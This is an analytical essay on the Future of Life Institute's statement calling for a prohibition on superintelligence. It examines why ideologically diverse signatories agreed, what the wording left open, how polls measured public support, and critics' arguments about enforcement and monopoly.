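Fear of losing control explains many of the signatures, but some signatories gave reasons that have little to do with control in either sense. Mary Robinson wrote about the foundations of our common humanity, and Moore's moral objection would stand even if the machines were proven obedient. Similarly, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* noted that the people who later endorsed FLI's Pro-Human Declaration, a longer list of AI principles from March 2026, don't necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

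### Different reasons for one conclusion

People can agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on the fundamental principle behind it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994) called this an incompletely theorised agreement. Judges disagree about liberty, equality and religion as sharply as other people do, and Sunstein argued that such agreements let them decide many cases quickly and go on working together.

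One of Sunstein's examples is the protection of endangered species. One person believes that we have obligations to nature as such, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure species will yield a medicine. All three can support the same law without agreeing on why. Sunstein also thought that staying silent about such reasons had moral value, since people who must live together show respect by not attacking each other's deepest commitments without need. A later article, *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995), adds that people who disagree on an abstraction move to something more particular. FLI did much the same when it left both Benanti's divine spark and Russell's extinction risk out of the operative sentence.

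Sunstein distinguished this from two other kinds of incomplete agreement. In the first, people accept a general principle but disagree about what follows from it. For example, people who all think murder is wrong may disagree about abortion. Legislators deliberately settle for this kind of agreement when they require a regulation to be "feasible" and leave an agency to decide what that means. In the second, people agree on a mid-level principle, such as a rule against racial discrimination, but disagree about the theory of equality behind it and about whether it permits affirmative action.

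The Statement is closer to the agreement on discrimination than to an agreement on a result, the kind that interested Sunstein most. Although "Prohibit this" sounds like a verdict that settles who has won, nobody can tell from the Statement alone whether a particular company training a particular model is in breach. The words "safely", "broad" and "strong" leave as much to later decision as "feasible" does in a statute. The signatories differ about why superintelligence is dangerous, and they may well differ about which projects the prohibition would stop.

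Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, two AI policy researchers, described the risks of such agreements in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to cooperate on particular policies with researchers who worry about far more capable future systems. They thought Sunstein's approach suited cases where a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent. The Statement's signatories would probably say that both conditions held in October 2025, since disagreements such as whether the soul exists would not be settled within Altman's five years.

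Stix and Maas warned that these agreements can be brittle, because nobody has worked out their limits. They can also end a debate too early, when more argument might have produced a better policy. The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on a vague principle such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", because people then stop discussing their differences without having gained a policy. The Statement is more specific than that. Altman could sign a call for responsible development, but he did not sign the Statement. It is still far less specific than the policies Stix and Maas recommended, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

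### Would the agreement survive a change of power?

Incompletely theorised agreement is easy to confuse with a better-known idea, the overlapping consensus. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, John Rawls (1987) asked how a democracy with opposed religions and philosophies could stay stable for generations. He hoped that citizens could all support one political conception of justice, a set of principles for society's main institutions, each for reasons from their own outlook. In his model case, one group supports basic liberties because its faith teaches toleration, another because it accepts the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill, and a third because it finds the political values sufficient by themselves.

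Sunstein called the two ideas related but "far from the same". Rawls was more interested in how people who disagree about particulars can still agree on abstractions, and Sunstein in the reverse. Rawls's overlapping consensus is also more demanding, because people must support the shared principles on moral grounds and keep supporting them even if their own side becomes strong enough to ignore everyone else. Otherwise they have only a *modus vivendi*, a truce that lasts as long as the balance of power does. Rawls's example of such a truce was religious toleration in the sixteenth century. Catholics and Protestants each thought a ruler should repress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough.

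The Statement falls short of an overlapping consensus in Rawls's full sense because it concerns a ban on one technology, not a conception of justice. His test for telling a consensus from a truce is still useful, and it asks whether each group of signatories would keep supporting the ban if it came to power alone. Benanti and Moore would have little reason to drop it, since their objections don't depend on who builds the machine. The populist right is harder to predict. A government that distrusted Silicon Valley but trusted itself might accept an American superintelligence under its own command, especially if it believed that China was close to having one. Security officials of any party might be tempted too. This is speculation, but it suggests that some of the support is closer to a truce than to a consensus.

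### What signatories of the pause letter said

The most direct evidence about why people sign FLI's letters concerns the 2023 pause letter. For *Why They're Worried*, written for a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories with public addresses or links to MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter described. They worried about misinformation, unhealthy attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, concentrated power and damage to the environment. They agreed that AI development was moving too fast.

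This closely matches the pattern Sunstein described. The sample was small, though, and people who answered the email may differ from those who didn't. The respondents were also largely academics and technologists, so their answers are a poor guide to the motives of signatories from other fields, such as talk radio. But the comments in FLI's 2025 release fit the same pattern, giving several reasons for one demand.

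The interviews also support a less flattering explanation, that some people sign letters despite disagreeing with much of the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi told Struckman and Kupiec that he had "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter he signed. Benjamin Rosman, a professor in South Africa, said that signatories sign if a document's sentiment matches their own on average. Such a signature is weak evidence that the signatory agrees with any particular demand.

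### How cheap was a signature?

Most signatories of the Statement gave up very little, since they promised no money or votes and took on no duties. In an exchange that Zvi reproduced, the AI policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the prohibition "would not feel nice to sign". If Ball is right, people agreed because FLI had not yet asked them for anything difficult.

This must be part of the explanation, but some people did have something to lose by signing. Leo Gao signed a call to prohibit his own employer's main project. Altman and Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement, did not sign this one. A text with no content would not have divided the industry in that way. Vardi's kind of signature is also harder to give to a single sentence. Someone who disagrees with almost every line of a long letter may still like its general direction, but the Statement contains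 little to endorse besides the prohibition on superintelligence.

The vagueness also matters less if people signed mainly to be seen objecting. In *Rational Ritual*, the political scientist Michael Chwe (2001) studied coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if others do too. A protester, for example, may want to march only if the crowd is large enough to make arrests unlikely. The protesters need common knowledge of the march, which means that each of them knows about it, knows that the others know, and so on.

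Chwe illustrated the point with two co-workers who get separated on a crowded bus. A friend on the pavement shouts to them both to join her for a drink. Each would like to go, but only if the other does. One hears the shout and sees the other look up and search the crowd, but can't tell whether the other has spotted him, so he stays on the bus even though both heard the invitation.

Chwe argued that ceremonies, rallies and big broadcasts help with this problem because people in the audience know that others are watching too. In a shorter article, Chwe described a soap opera that seemed to influence villagers only when they heard it over the village loudspeaker or at community meetings. An experiment in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* also supports the argument. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try for a larger one that depended on a partner making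 the same choice. More of them tried for the larger profit when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners.

FLI's public list of names worked like the loudspeaker, and the mixture of names probably helped. Chwe observed that common knowledge forms more easily in close groups, where a person's friends know one another. Bannon's listeners and Susan Rice's former colleagues are not such a group, and few of them would normally learn what the other side thought about AI. Newspapers around the world reported on a single page with both names on it, so both audiences could learn this at once.

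Chwe's account fits the tens of thousands who signed after the launch better than the hundreds who signed before it, since the early signatories had no public list. FLI may have told them privately who else was signing, but that would have done less than a public list to show each of them what the others knew. Bengio and Hinton needed less reassurance because they had been warning about AI in public for years.

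Chwe also pointed out that common knowledge requires a shared way of understanding the message. Readers of the list can be confident that Bannon and Bengio both oppose a rush to superintelligence, which FLI's preamble was meant to establish, but the two men may mean different things by "controllably".

### A common opponent

Dislike of the technology companies unites some people who share little else. Bannon appeared at the September 2026 event alongside Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that both criticised AI billionaires for moving too quickly. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Sanders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were "fighting for the same thing".

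However, this evidence comes from 2026. Bannon gave no reason in FLI's release when he signed in 2025, and his speech came after eleven more months of news about AI. A common opponent also doesn't explain much of the list well. Steve Wozniak and Richard Branson are hardly enemies of big business, some signatories work for the AI developers, and Bengio's comment in the release doesn't criticize the companies.

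People who objected only to corporate power could also have asked for better remedies, such as breaking up the companies or taxing them. The Statement's prohibition would apply to a government laboratory as much as to Google. Still, a shared opponent probably made it easier for left and right to appear together. Politicians and broadcasters risk annoying their supporters when they cooperate with the other side, and the risk is smaller when those supporters already dislike the target.

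### FLI's choice of people

FLI wrote and circulated the Statement, Fortune reported, so the prominent signatories are not a representative sample of any group. According to Struckman and Kupiec, FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry before publishing the pause letter in 2023. It very likely did something similar in 2025.

The variety of names shows that a prohibition has some support in several political camps, but not how common that support is in any of them. If, say, only one prominent American conservative in fifty favoured a prohibition, an organiser who approached five hundred would still find ten supporters, enough to make a petition look bipartisan. To judge from the list how common the view is, one would need to know how many people FLI approached and how many declined.

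Selection explains very well why the list looks as it does, but not why Bannon and Rice were both willing to sign. The statement's wording helps explain that.

### What FLI left out

FLI left at least four questions open in the operative sentence: who would enforce the prohibition, which systems it would cover, which harm mattered most and what should happen to existing AI. Answering any of them would probably have driven away some supporters. The last column below is inference from the signatories' comments and politics, since none of them has said what would have made them refuse to sign.

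| Question left open | Possible addition | Who might have withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it? | An international agency | Bannon, Beck and others on the nationalist right |
| Which systems? | Any system trained with more than a fixed amount of computation | Moore and others who want powerful medical tools quickly |
| Which harm matters most? | "To prevent human extinction" | Robinson, Gordon-Levitt and others with different concerns |
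| What about existing AI? | Strict new limits on current systems | will.i.am, and employees of the developers |
| What about existing AI? | A promise to leave current systems alone | Gordon-Levitt and Benanti |

Even naming an American enforcer would have divided the signatories. Shepard and Birnbaum reported that Sanders wanted Congress to act on AI, while Bannon preferred executive action by President Trump. Someone who distrusts Trump would naturally choose Congress, while someone who thinks legislation would take too long would choose executive action.

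The closest comparison is the Rome appeal of September 2025, which made almost the same demand but also called for a binding treaty and much else. FLI left out the rest, and Bannon and Beck soon signed. The shorter text may have made it easier for them to sign, though it is unknown whether either man would have refused the longer one.

Vardi's signature on the pause letter is some evidence against this reading of the draft. He signed despite disagreeing with most of the letter, so an unwelcome clause does not always drive people away. But a professor can sign with private reservations without being challenged on them, while a broadcaster has an audience and rivals who would readily quote the clause. FLI would probably have lost more of its political signatories than its academic ones if it had added to the statement.

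### Two additions, worked through

If FLI had called for a prohibition "through a UN treaty", Robinson, a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, might have liked the Statement better. So might Beatrice Fihn, whose campaign against nuclear weapons helped bring about a UN treaty banning them. Bengio and Russell would probably still have signed, since they helped draft the Rome appeal, which already asked for a binding treaty.

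If the statement had demanded a UN treaty, Bannon would have been the most likely signatory to leave. Such a treaty would achieve little without China, and in September 2026 he wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI ecosystem from the Chinese Communist Party. At the same event, Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI. Curi presented this disagreement as a limit of the new political convergence, and *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (Javaid and Huo, 2026) also describes their policy proposals as far apart. The two men could share a stage despite disagreeing about a treaty, but they could hardly have signed a sentence that demanded one. Beck might have left too, since he has long attacked the UN as a threat to American sovereignty.

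Suppose FLI had instead called for a prohibition "to protect jobs". Trade unions would have had a stronger reason to join, and Bannon might well have been content. Branson might have objected that governments should not ban a technology because it saves labour. Moore wants companies to build powerful AI tools quickly, and those tools will replace some workers.

The addition would also have made the Statement incoherent, because its stated purpose would no longer have matched the test for lifting the prohibition. The first condition requires scientists to agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable. But a perfectly controllable superintelligence could do almost everyone's job, so meeting that condition would do nothing to protect employment and might make matters worse. Bengio and Russell would therefore have had good reason to refuse, even if they care deeply about workers.

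FLI kept economic worries in the preamble, so people who doubt that superintelligence would cause mass unemployment could still sign as long as they accepted that others fear it. If the demand had included that worry, every signatory would have had to share it.

### Why the public gets a veto

If the first condition stood alone, scientists would decide when the prohibition ended. That might satisfy Wolfsthal, but it would appeal much less to populists, who tend to think experts and companies already decide too much without asking ordinary people. The second condition gives the public a veto over the scientists.

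People who care about democracy for less populist reasons, such as Bengio and Benanti, have reason to like this condition too. Someone can trust scientists completely to judge whether a machine is safe and still think they have no special authority to decide whether humanity should live alongside it.

The condition is also useful to people who want the prohibition to be permanent. Moore can sign a text that allows for superintelligence one day because he may expect the public to keep refusing it. Bengio can sign in the hope that research will eventually persuade people, so the two don't have to agree on whether the prohibition will ever be lifted.

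All this depends on the word "and" between the two conditions, which lets either scientists or the public keep the prohibition in place. If FLI had written "or", a popular vote could have ended the prohibition while scientists still thought superintelligence dangerous, or scientists could have ended it while the public was still opposed. Either possibility would have alienated part of the coalition.

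The conditions did not win over everyone they might have been meant for. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that FLI had added "until proven safe" as a compromise to appeal to people like Ball. Ball replied that this was the part that concerned him, because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed under it. He said he would have stayed silent if the text had just opposed superintelligence forever.

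"Buy-in" is a vague term, which makes the statement easier to sign. A populist may take it to mean a referendum, a legislator a vote in Congress, and a pollster a large majority in a survey. A company might count its sales. If FLI had written a law, it would have had to choose among these meanings, and its choice would have left some signatories with less power than they thought they had.

### Which explanations hold up

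The signatories' own words best support the second explanation, that they reached one conclusion for different reasons. Fear of losing control is the most common reason, but it can't explain the whole list because it is too ambiguous and too many people gave other reasons. Hostility to the technology companies may be the main motive for some signatories but seems irrelevant to others. The evidence doesn't show whether Bannon signed because he feared the machines, their owners or both.

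FLI's selection of people and its loose wording clearly helped. It is harder to tell whether the signatories really agreed, for different reasons, or were merely willing to sign something vague. A signature doesn't show whether someone firmly wants a prohibition or only likes the general sentiment. Interviews like those of Struckman and Kupiec, with the people who declined as well as those who signed, could help to distinguish the two, as could asking each signatory to endorse a more specific text.

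## Does the public want what the Statement asks for?

Public opinion matters more for the Statement than for most petitions, because the prohibition it calls for would stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in". In a national poll that FLI commissioned and published three days before the Statement, about two-thirds of Americans said that nobody should build superintelligence yet. In later polls, support for broadly similar restrictions has ranged from 21% to 82%, depending largely on the wording and on which other options the pollster offered.

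### FLI's poll of October 2025

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for its report *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm reached them by text message and through an online panel, and gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

Respondents read that "superhuman AI", the poll's term for superintelligence, means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, a description close to FLI's preamble. They also read that many researchers expect it to follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks, and that proponents promise enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. They rated six benefits as reasons to develop it and six risks as reasons not to. The framing was fairly even-handed, though people who have just read about extinction may answer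 more cautiously than people who haven't.

The main question asked how anyone should develop superhuman AI, if at all. The two approximate figures below come from subtraction.

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe | 34% |
| Answers the firm classed as "ambiguous" | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | about 11% |
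| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Not sure | about 4% |

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) added the first two rows to get its headline figure of 64%. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, which FLI's press release describes as support for robust regulation, and 12% opposed it. In another question, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. This figure is separate from the headline 64%, and a pause on all advanced AI would go well beyond the Statement.

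Democrats and Republicans differed little. Bryson Gillette found that the headline 64% were ideologically similar to adults in general. Republicans made up 47% of the 16% who wanted development to go ahead, and Democrats made up 44% of the ambiguous group, so each was somewhat over-represented there. Heavily regulated development was the most popular option in both parties. Views differed more by sex and age. Two-thirds of those who wanted development to go ahead were men, and 39% were under 35.

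FLI also stresses that better-informed people were more cautious. Among the highest scorers on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% were in the "never" or "not yet" groups, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But the quiz included questions about whether AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who follows the debate about AI risk would get those right, so the quiz partly measures exposure to FLI's own concerns. People who called themselves advanced or expert, however, were over-represented among those who wanted to go ahead.

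### Do 95% of Americans oppose a race?

In the press release, Hardin quotes Tegmark as saying, "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Tegmark evidently subtracted the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" from 100%.

The remaining 95% includes the roughly 11% who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. These people can't easily be counted as opponents of a race, because in October 2025 the normal business of OpenAI and its rivals was a race, as FLI itself repeatedly pointed out. The 95% also includes everyone who was ambiguous or unsure. The same arithmetic would imply that 70% of Americans don't want a permanent ban on superhuman AI, because only 30% chose "never". Tegmark could correctly reply that 95% didn't choose the fastest option, but that doesn't show that they oppose a race.

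Even the 5% depends on how the question was asked. In another part of the survey, people could support several approaches at once, and 39% of the lowest scorers on the quiz supported unrestricted development. The lowest scorers are 15% of the sample, so these supporters alone amount to about 6% of all adults. The full figure must be higher, since 39% of daily AI users also supported it.

The 64% is much easier to defend, and it is a clear majority. Tegmark didn't need the larger number.

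### What the 64% agreed to

Fortune reported that 64% of respondents opposed developing superintelligence until it is "provably safe and controllable". FLI's press release referred instead to "scientific agreement" that it is safe. According to Bryson Gillette, the answer respondents chose was about *confirming* that the technology can be controlled and made safe.

These are different standards. "Provably safe" suggests something like a mathematical guarantee, which engineers don't offer for bridges. A developer might claim to have confirmed safety after good test results. The Statement requires "broad scientific consensus", so someone who would accept OpenAI's assurance of safety could choose the poll's second answer and still reject the Statement.

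The 30% who answered "never" pose a different problem for FLI. They support a prohibition now but would not lift it even if both conditions held, so FLI can fairly count them as opponents of building superintelligence today, but not as supporters of the conditions.

The answers also left out the second condition, so nobody had to say whether the public should have a veto over a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. Asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, respondents' top choice was international scientific organisations, with national regulators a close second, according to the Future of Life Institute. That fits the first condition better than the second. Even so, a verdict from scientists might not satisfy everyone. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), which surveyed 2,519 adults the same month, found that AI in general was not a polarised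 issue but that the parties differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

### A second poll, closer to the Statement's words

On 19 and 20 February 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tested the principles it was about to publish in the Pro-Human Declaration in a web-panel poll of 1,004 likely voters. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the questions and results, which have a margin of error of 4.7 points.

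One question nearly repeated the Statement. Respondents said whether they agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it and scientists broadly agreed that "it can be done safely and controllably". Forty-five per cent strongly agreed and 24% somewhat agreed, for the 69% that FLI advertises. Nine per cent disagreed and 24% were not sure.

On its website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) shortens this to 69% wanting superintelligence "prohibited until proven safe". This summary leaves out the references to scientists and the public that respondents had read, so the question matched FLI's demand more closely than the summary suggests.

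The result looks weaker beside the survey's other principles on keeping humans in charge. Of the seven, the prohibition got the least agreement. By comparison, 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, 69% of them strongly. Almost a quarter of voters had no view on prohibiting superintelligence, even after FLI had put the case for human control to them several times.

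The website's most prominent figure, that Americans chose human control over speed by 80% to 10%, comes from a question that combined several issues. Respondents had to choose between two long paragraphs. The first combined human control with protecting children, privacy, family relationships, limits on concentrated power and corporate accountability. The second combined fast progress with low barriers, narrow liability and leaving decisions to markets. Someone who wanted both rapid progress and strong privacy rights had no suitable answer, and the first option included protecting children, which few people oppose.

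The bundling made little difference here, though. The better figure to cite comes from an earlier question about human control alone. Voters chose control by 77% to 11% over the alternative, which was independence for AI on the grounds that "speed and scale matter".

### Agreement bias and missing alternatives

People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, whatever the content, especially on subjects they have thought little about. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It inflates support for any proposal in an agree-or-disagree format, even when two proposals contradict each other.

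In FLI's first poll, for example, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, yet the approach they supported most was "heavily regulated" development. More than half therefore supported each, so at least a few must have supported both, although a sample of 2,000 can't have included many AI workers. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, summarises an Ipsos survey in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it. Those two views are compatible but in tension, and respondents didn't have to choose between them.

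The usual remedy is to make respondents choose between two policies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used several such choices in a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters. One option was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Respondents preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

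About two-thirds of the ban's support disappeared when voters could choose strict rules instead. The institute concluded that much of the support for a ban was really opposition to leaving AI unregulated. The same applies to the 64% in FLI's poll, because FLI's main question did not include the option of proceeding under mandatory standards. People who wanted tough regulation had to choose between "never", "not yet" and an option that sounded careless, and many would have picked "not yet".

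| Poll | What voters or adults could choose | Support for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, October 2025 | Several answers, from "never" to "as quickly as possible" | 64% |
| FLI, February 2026 | Agree or disagree with a near copy of the Statement | 69% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% |
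| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

The 21% is not a reliable measure of support for the Statement, because the ban in that question would have stopped every system stronger than those of June 2026. That makes it closer to the pause letter, whereas the Statement would allow nearly all of those systems. The Statement is also compatible with mandatory standards, and the standards that voters preferred explicitly included preventing AI from evading human control. A better test would have voters choose between strict standards for ordinary AI alone and the same standards plus a prohibition on superintelligence.

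The AI Policy Institute isn't neutral either. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who signed the Statement, speaks for the results in its *New Polling*. Given that connection, the institute had little reason to publish a result in which a ban loses by 45 points, which makes the result more credible.

### Polls by organisations without a campaign

The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, while the AI Policy Institute used panels that people choose to join. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too fast, though the gap between the parties was wider than in FLI's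 poll.

The 64% is a coincidence. Somebody can think AI is moving too fast and want a tax, a new regulator or just more time to adjust. More relevantly, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. The eight-in-ten figure agrees well with FLI's 77%, and AP-NORC, unlike FLI, was not promoting a declaration.

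Other American polls found similar unease about AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, 57% said AI's costs outweigh its benefits and 34% said the reverse, The Washington Times (2026) reported. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), 53% thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and 16% thought it would make them better. Anthropic's own survey found that only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*.

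Outside the United States, Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) finds that people across 25 countries are, on balance, more concerned than excited about AI. Futurism quotes Pew as saying that people who felt more excited than concerned were not the largest group in any country.

None of these questions mentions superintelligence or a prohibition. The answers show that the public's unease also appears in polls FLI didn't run, which makes FLI's results more believable. But the direct evidence on prohibition comes from two organisations that campaign on AI risk. FLI wrote in 2025 that it knew of no earlier large public survey on the subject and encouraged independent researchers to run more.

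### Jobs, children and extinction

A finding by the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants more public action on AI risk, seems to undercut FLI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the foundation found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, after job losses and the effect on relationships.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, the two days before the Statement came out. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

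By making people choose between messages, this method shows which ones they care about more. FLI's poll had people rate each risk separately. In Bryson Gillette's results for superhuman AI, the highest-rated risks scored 66% and the lowest 61%, so the ranking means almost nothing, even though FLI announced that extinction and replacement by AI were among the top reasons not to develop it.

However, Trippenbach and colleagues measured what would move people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, rather than what worries them. In Seismic's separate survey of about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. According to the paper, various polls also find around 60% concerned about losing control of AI, so levels of concern about the three are nearly equal.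 In addition, each theme was tested with only three messages, and a single unpopular one pulled down the average for mental health.

The finding suggests that support for a prohibition is shallow, not that people reject it, since someone can support it and never write to a senator about it. The same survey found that people rank AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when an issue gets little public attention, lobbyists and officials mostly settle it. FLI could therefore lose to companies that care far more about the issue, even with 69% of voters on its side.

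That may change. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

### How would anyone measure buy-in?

FLI has never set a numerical threshold for "strong public buy-in." A commenter on Zvi's post about the Statement doubted that any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met the Statement's two conditions. That is probably right, but people accepted mobile phones by buying them. They couldn't accept superintelligence that way, because the Statement calls for a prohibition on development, which would leave none to buy. The public would have to consent in advance, through a poll, a vote or a legislature.

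A poll is the cheapest way to measure public support and the easiest to manipulate. Suppose the threshold for support were 60%. In FLI's own survey, 67% said that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% said that the danger of losing control was a good reason not to. At least 33% of respondents must have said both. A pollster could therefore get more than 60% for or against development by choosing which reason to ask about.

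Fixing the wording in advance and having an independent pollster run the survey would help, but someone would still have to choose how much public support is enough. FLI's results give a rough idea of how much that choice matters. If scientists reached a consensus tomorrow and this satisfied everyone who answered "not yet", that group and the 16% who already want to go ahead would make up 50% of adults. Adding everyone who was ambiguous or unsure gives 70%, and the remaining 30% said "never". A threshold of 50% might then be met almost at once, while a threshold of 75% would amount to a permanent ban. Bengio and Moore could both sign because nobody had chosen a threshold.

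Those shares will change. A commentator at The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, said that public opinion on AI is still forming and that "nothing is stable or stagnant". One month of favorable polls would therefore be a poor reason to end the prohibition, especially since nobody could count on reversing the decision once a superintelligence existed.

A referendum would give people a reason to think harder, because their answer would count. But the United States has no national referendum, and developers could outspend almost anyone in a campaign. Kokotajlo's former colleagues at OpenAI were already talking about persuading the public to support AGI.

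A democracy usually consents through its legislature, and a "strong" majority there could be defined precisely, for example as the two-thirds of senators that the US Constitution requires for a treaty. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* leans toward this approach, since it asks for "democratic support, not unilateral corporate or government decree" on AI's role in society. That would seem to stop a president from lifting the prohibition alone. But voters may not accept that Congress speaks for them on AI. Labow reports that 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

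A legislative supermajority, backed by independent polls using the same question over several years, would probably be the hardest of these tests to rig, but it would cover only one country. The Statement doesn't limit "public" to Americans, and a superintelligence built in California would affect people in Kenya, where Futurism reports that 12% of adults had heard a lot about AI. Across the 25 countries in Pew Research Center's survey, a median of 14% of adults had heard nothing at all about it, and they can hardly be said to have bought in, whatever the Senate decides.

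## Is it reasonable to demand a ban without saying how it would work?

Within days of the Statement's release, Dean Ball, a fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called it counterproductive and silly. He objected that the signatories had demanded a prohibition without facing what governments would have to do to carry it out. Ball had recently spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit. In an interview on its podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence arriving within twenty years at upwards of 80%.

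Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed Ball's criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter. Several people defended it, including Tegmark, Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon overtakes people. Zvi, who signed the Statement, wrote up the exchange. He quoted some of Ball's and Kokotajlo's replies but gave Krishnan's, Alexander's and Tegmark's arguments in his own words.

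Krishnan's label doesn't fit the text, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence and praises other AI. Zvi also noticed that Krishnan had said he did not expect even AGI soon, in which case the prohibition would stop very little for years. Krishnan could answer that he fears what regulators would do with such a rule, whatever the text says. That fear is sensible, but it is an objection to bad enforcement.

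### Ball's argument

Ball gave a fuller version of his case later in 2025, in a debate with Tegmark that Shapira published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Put into steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least big parts of it.
2. A prohibition that lasts until superintelligence is known to be safe would stop people from building those parts.
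3. So either nobody does the research and the prohibition never ends, or governments let one specially sanctioned group do it.
4. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel".
5. Such a monopoly would be dangerous in its own right.

If all this is correct, a prohibition that lasts until scientists are satisfied leads to either a permanent ban or an alarming concentration of power.

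The Statement's wording would allow a laboratory to go on training and studying any system short of superintelligence, so it doesn't imply that a prohibition would stop the necessary research. Ball replied to Alexander that he didn't see how existing research "could really proceed, in practice". Whether he is right depends on which projects governments forbid. If they forbade only those with a substantial chance of producing a superintelligence, as Zvi would have them do, most of today's research could continue.

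But the people who have worked out a prohibition in most detail agree with Ball that it couldn't. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, describes what the Statement's demand could look like in practice, and proposes banning some research as well as large training runs. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power each year, so a limit on computing power alone would gradually stop working. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

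### Does a ban create a monopoly?

A participant in the exchange, whom Zvi names only as Simeon, argued that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power. For example, governments forbid companies to sell untested medicines, and many companies still run drug trials. Russell told FLI that the Statement is "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". If so, any company that took those measures could go ahead without a special exemption.

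The wording of the first condition makes this harder than Russell suggests. When a drug regulator approves one company's drug, its rivals must still prove that theirs are safe. The Statement has no company-by-company test. Once scientists agree that superintelligence "will be done safely" and the public accepts it, the prohibition lifts for everybody, including careless companies. Few scientists would ever agree that every developer will do it safely, though they might agree about a single project under close supervision.

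Scher and colleagues similarly include the creation of a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting their restrictions, along with an established consensus that alignment methods work. Such a project would be close to the sanctioned monopoly that Ball predicted, and supporters of a prohibition are proposing it.

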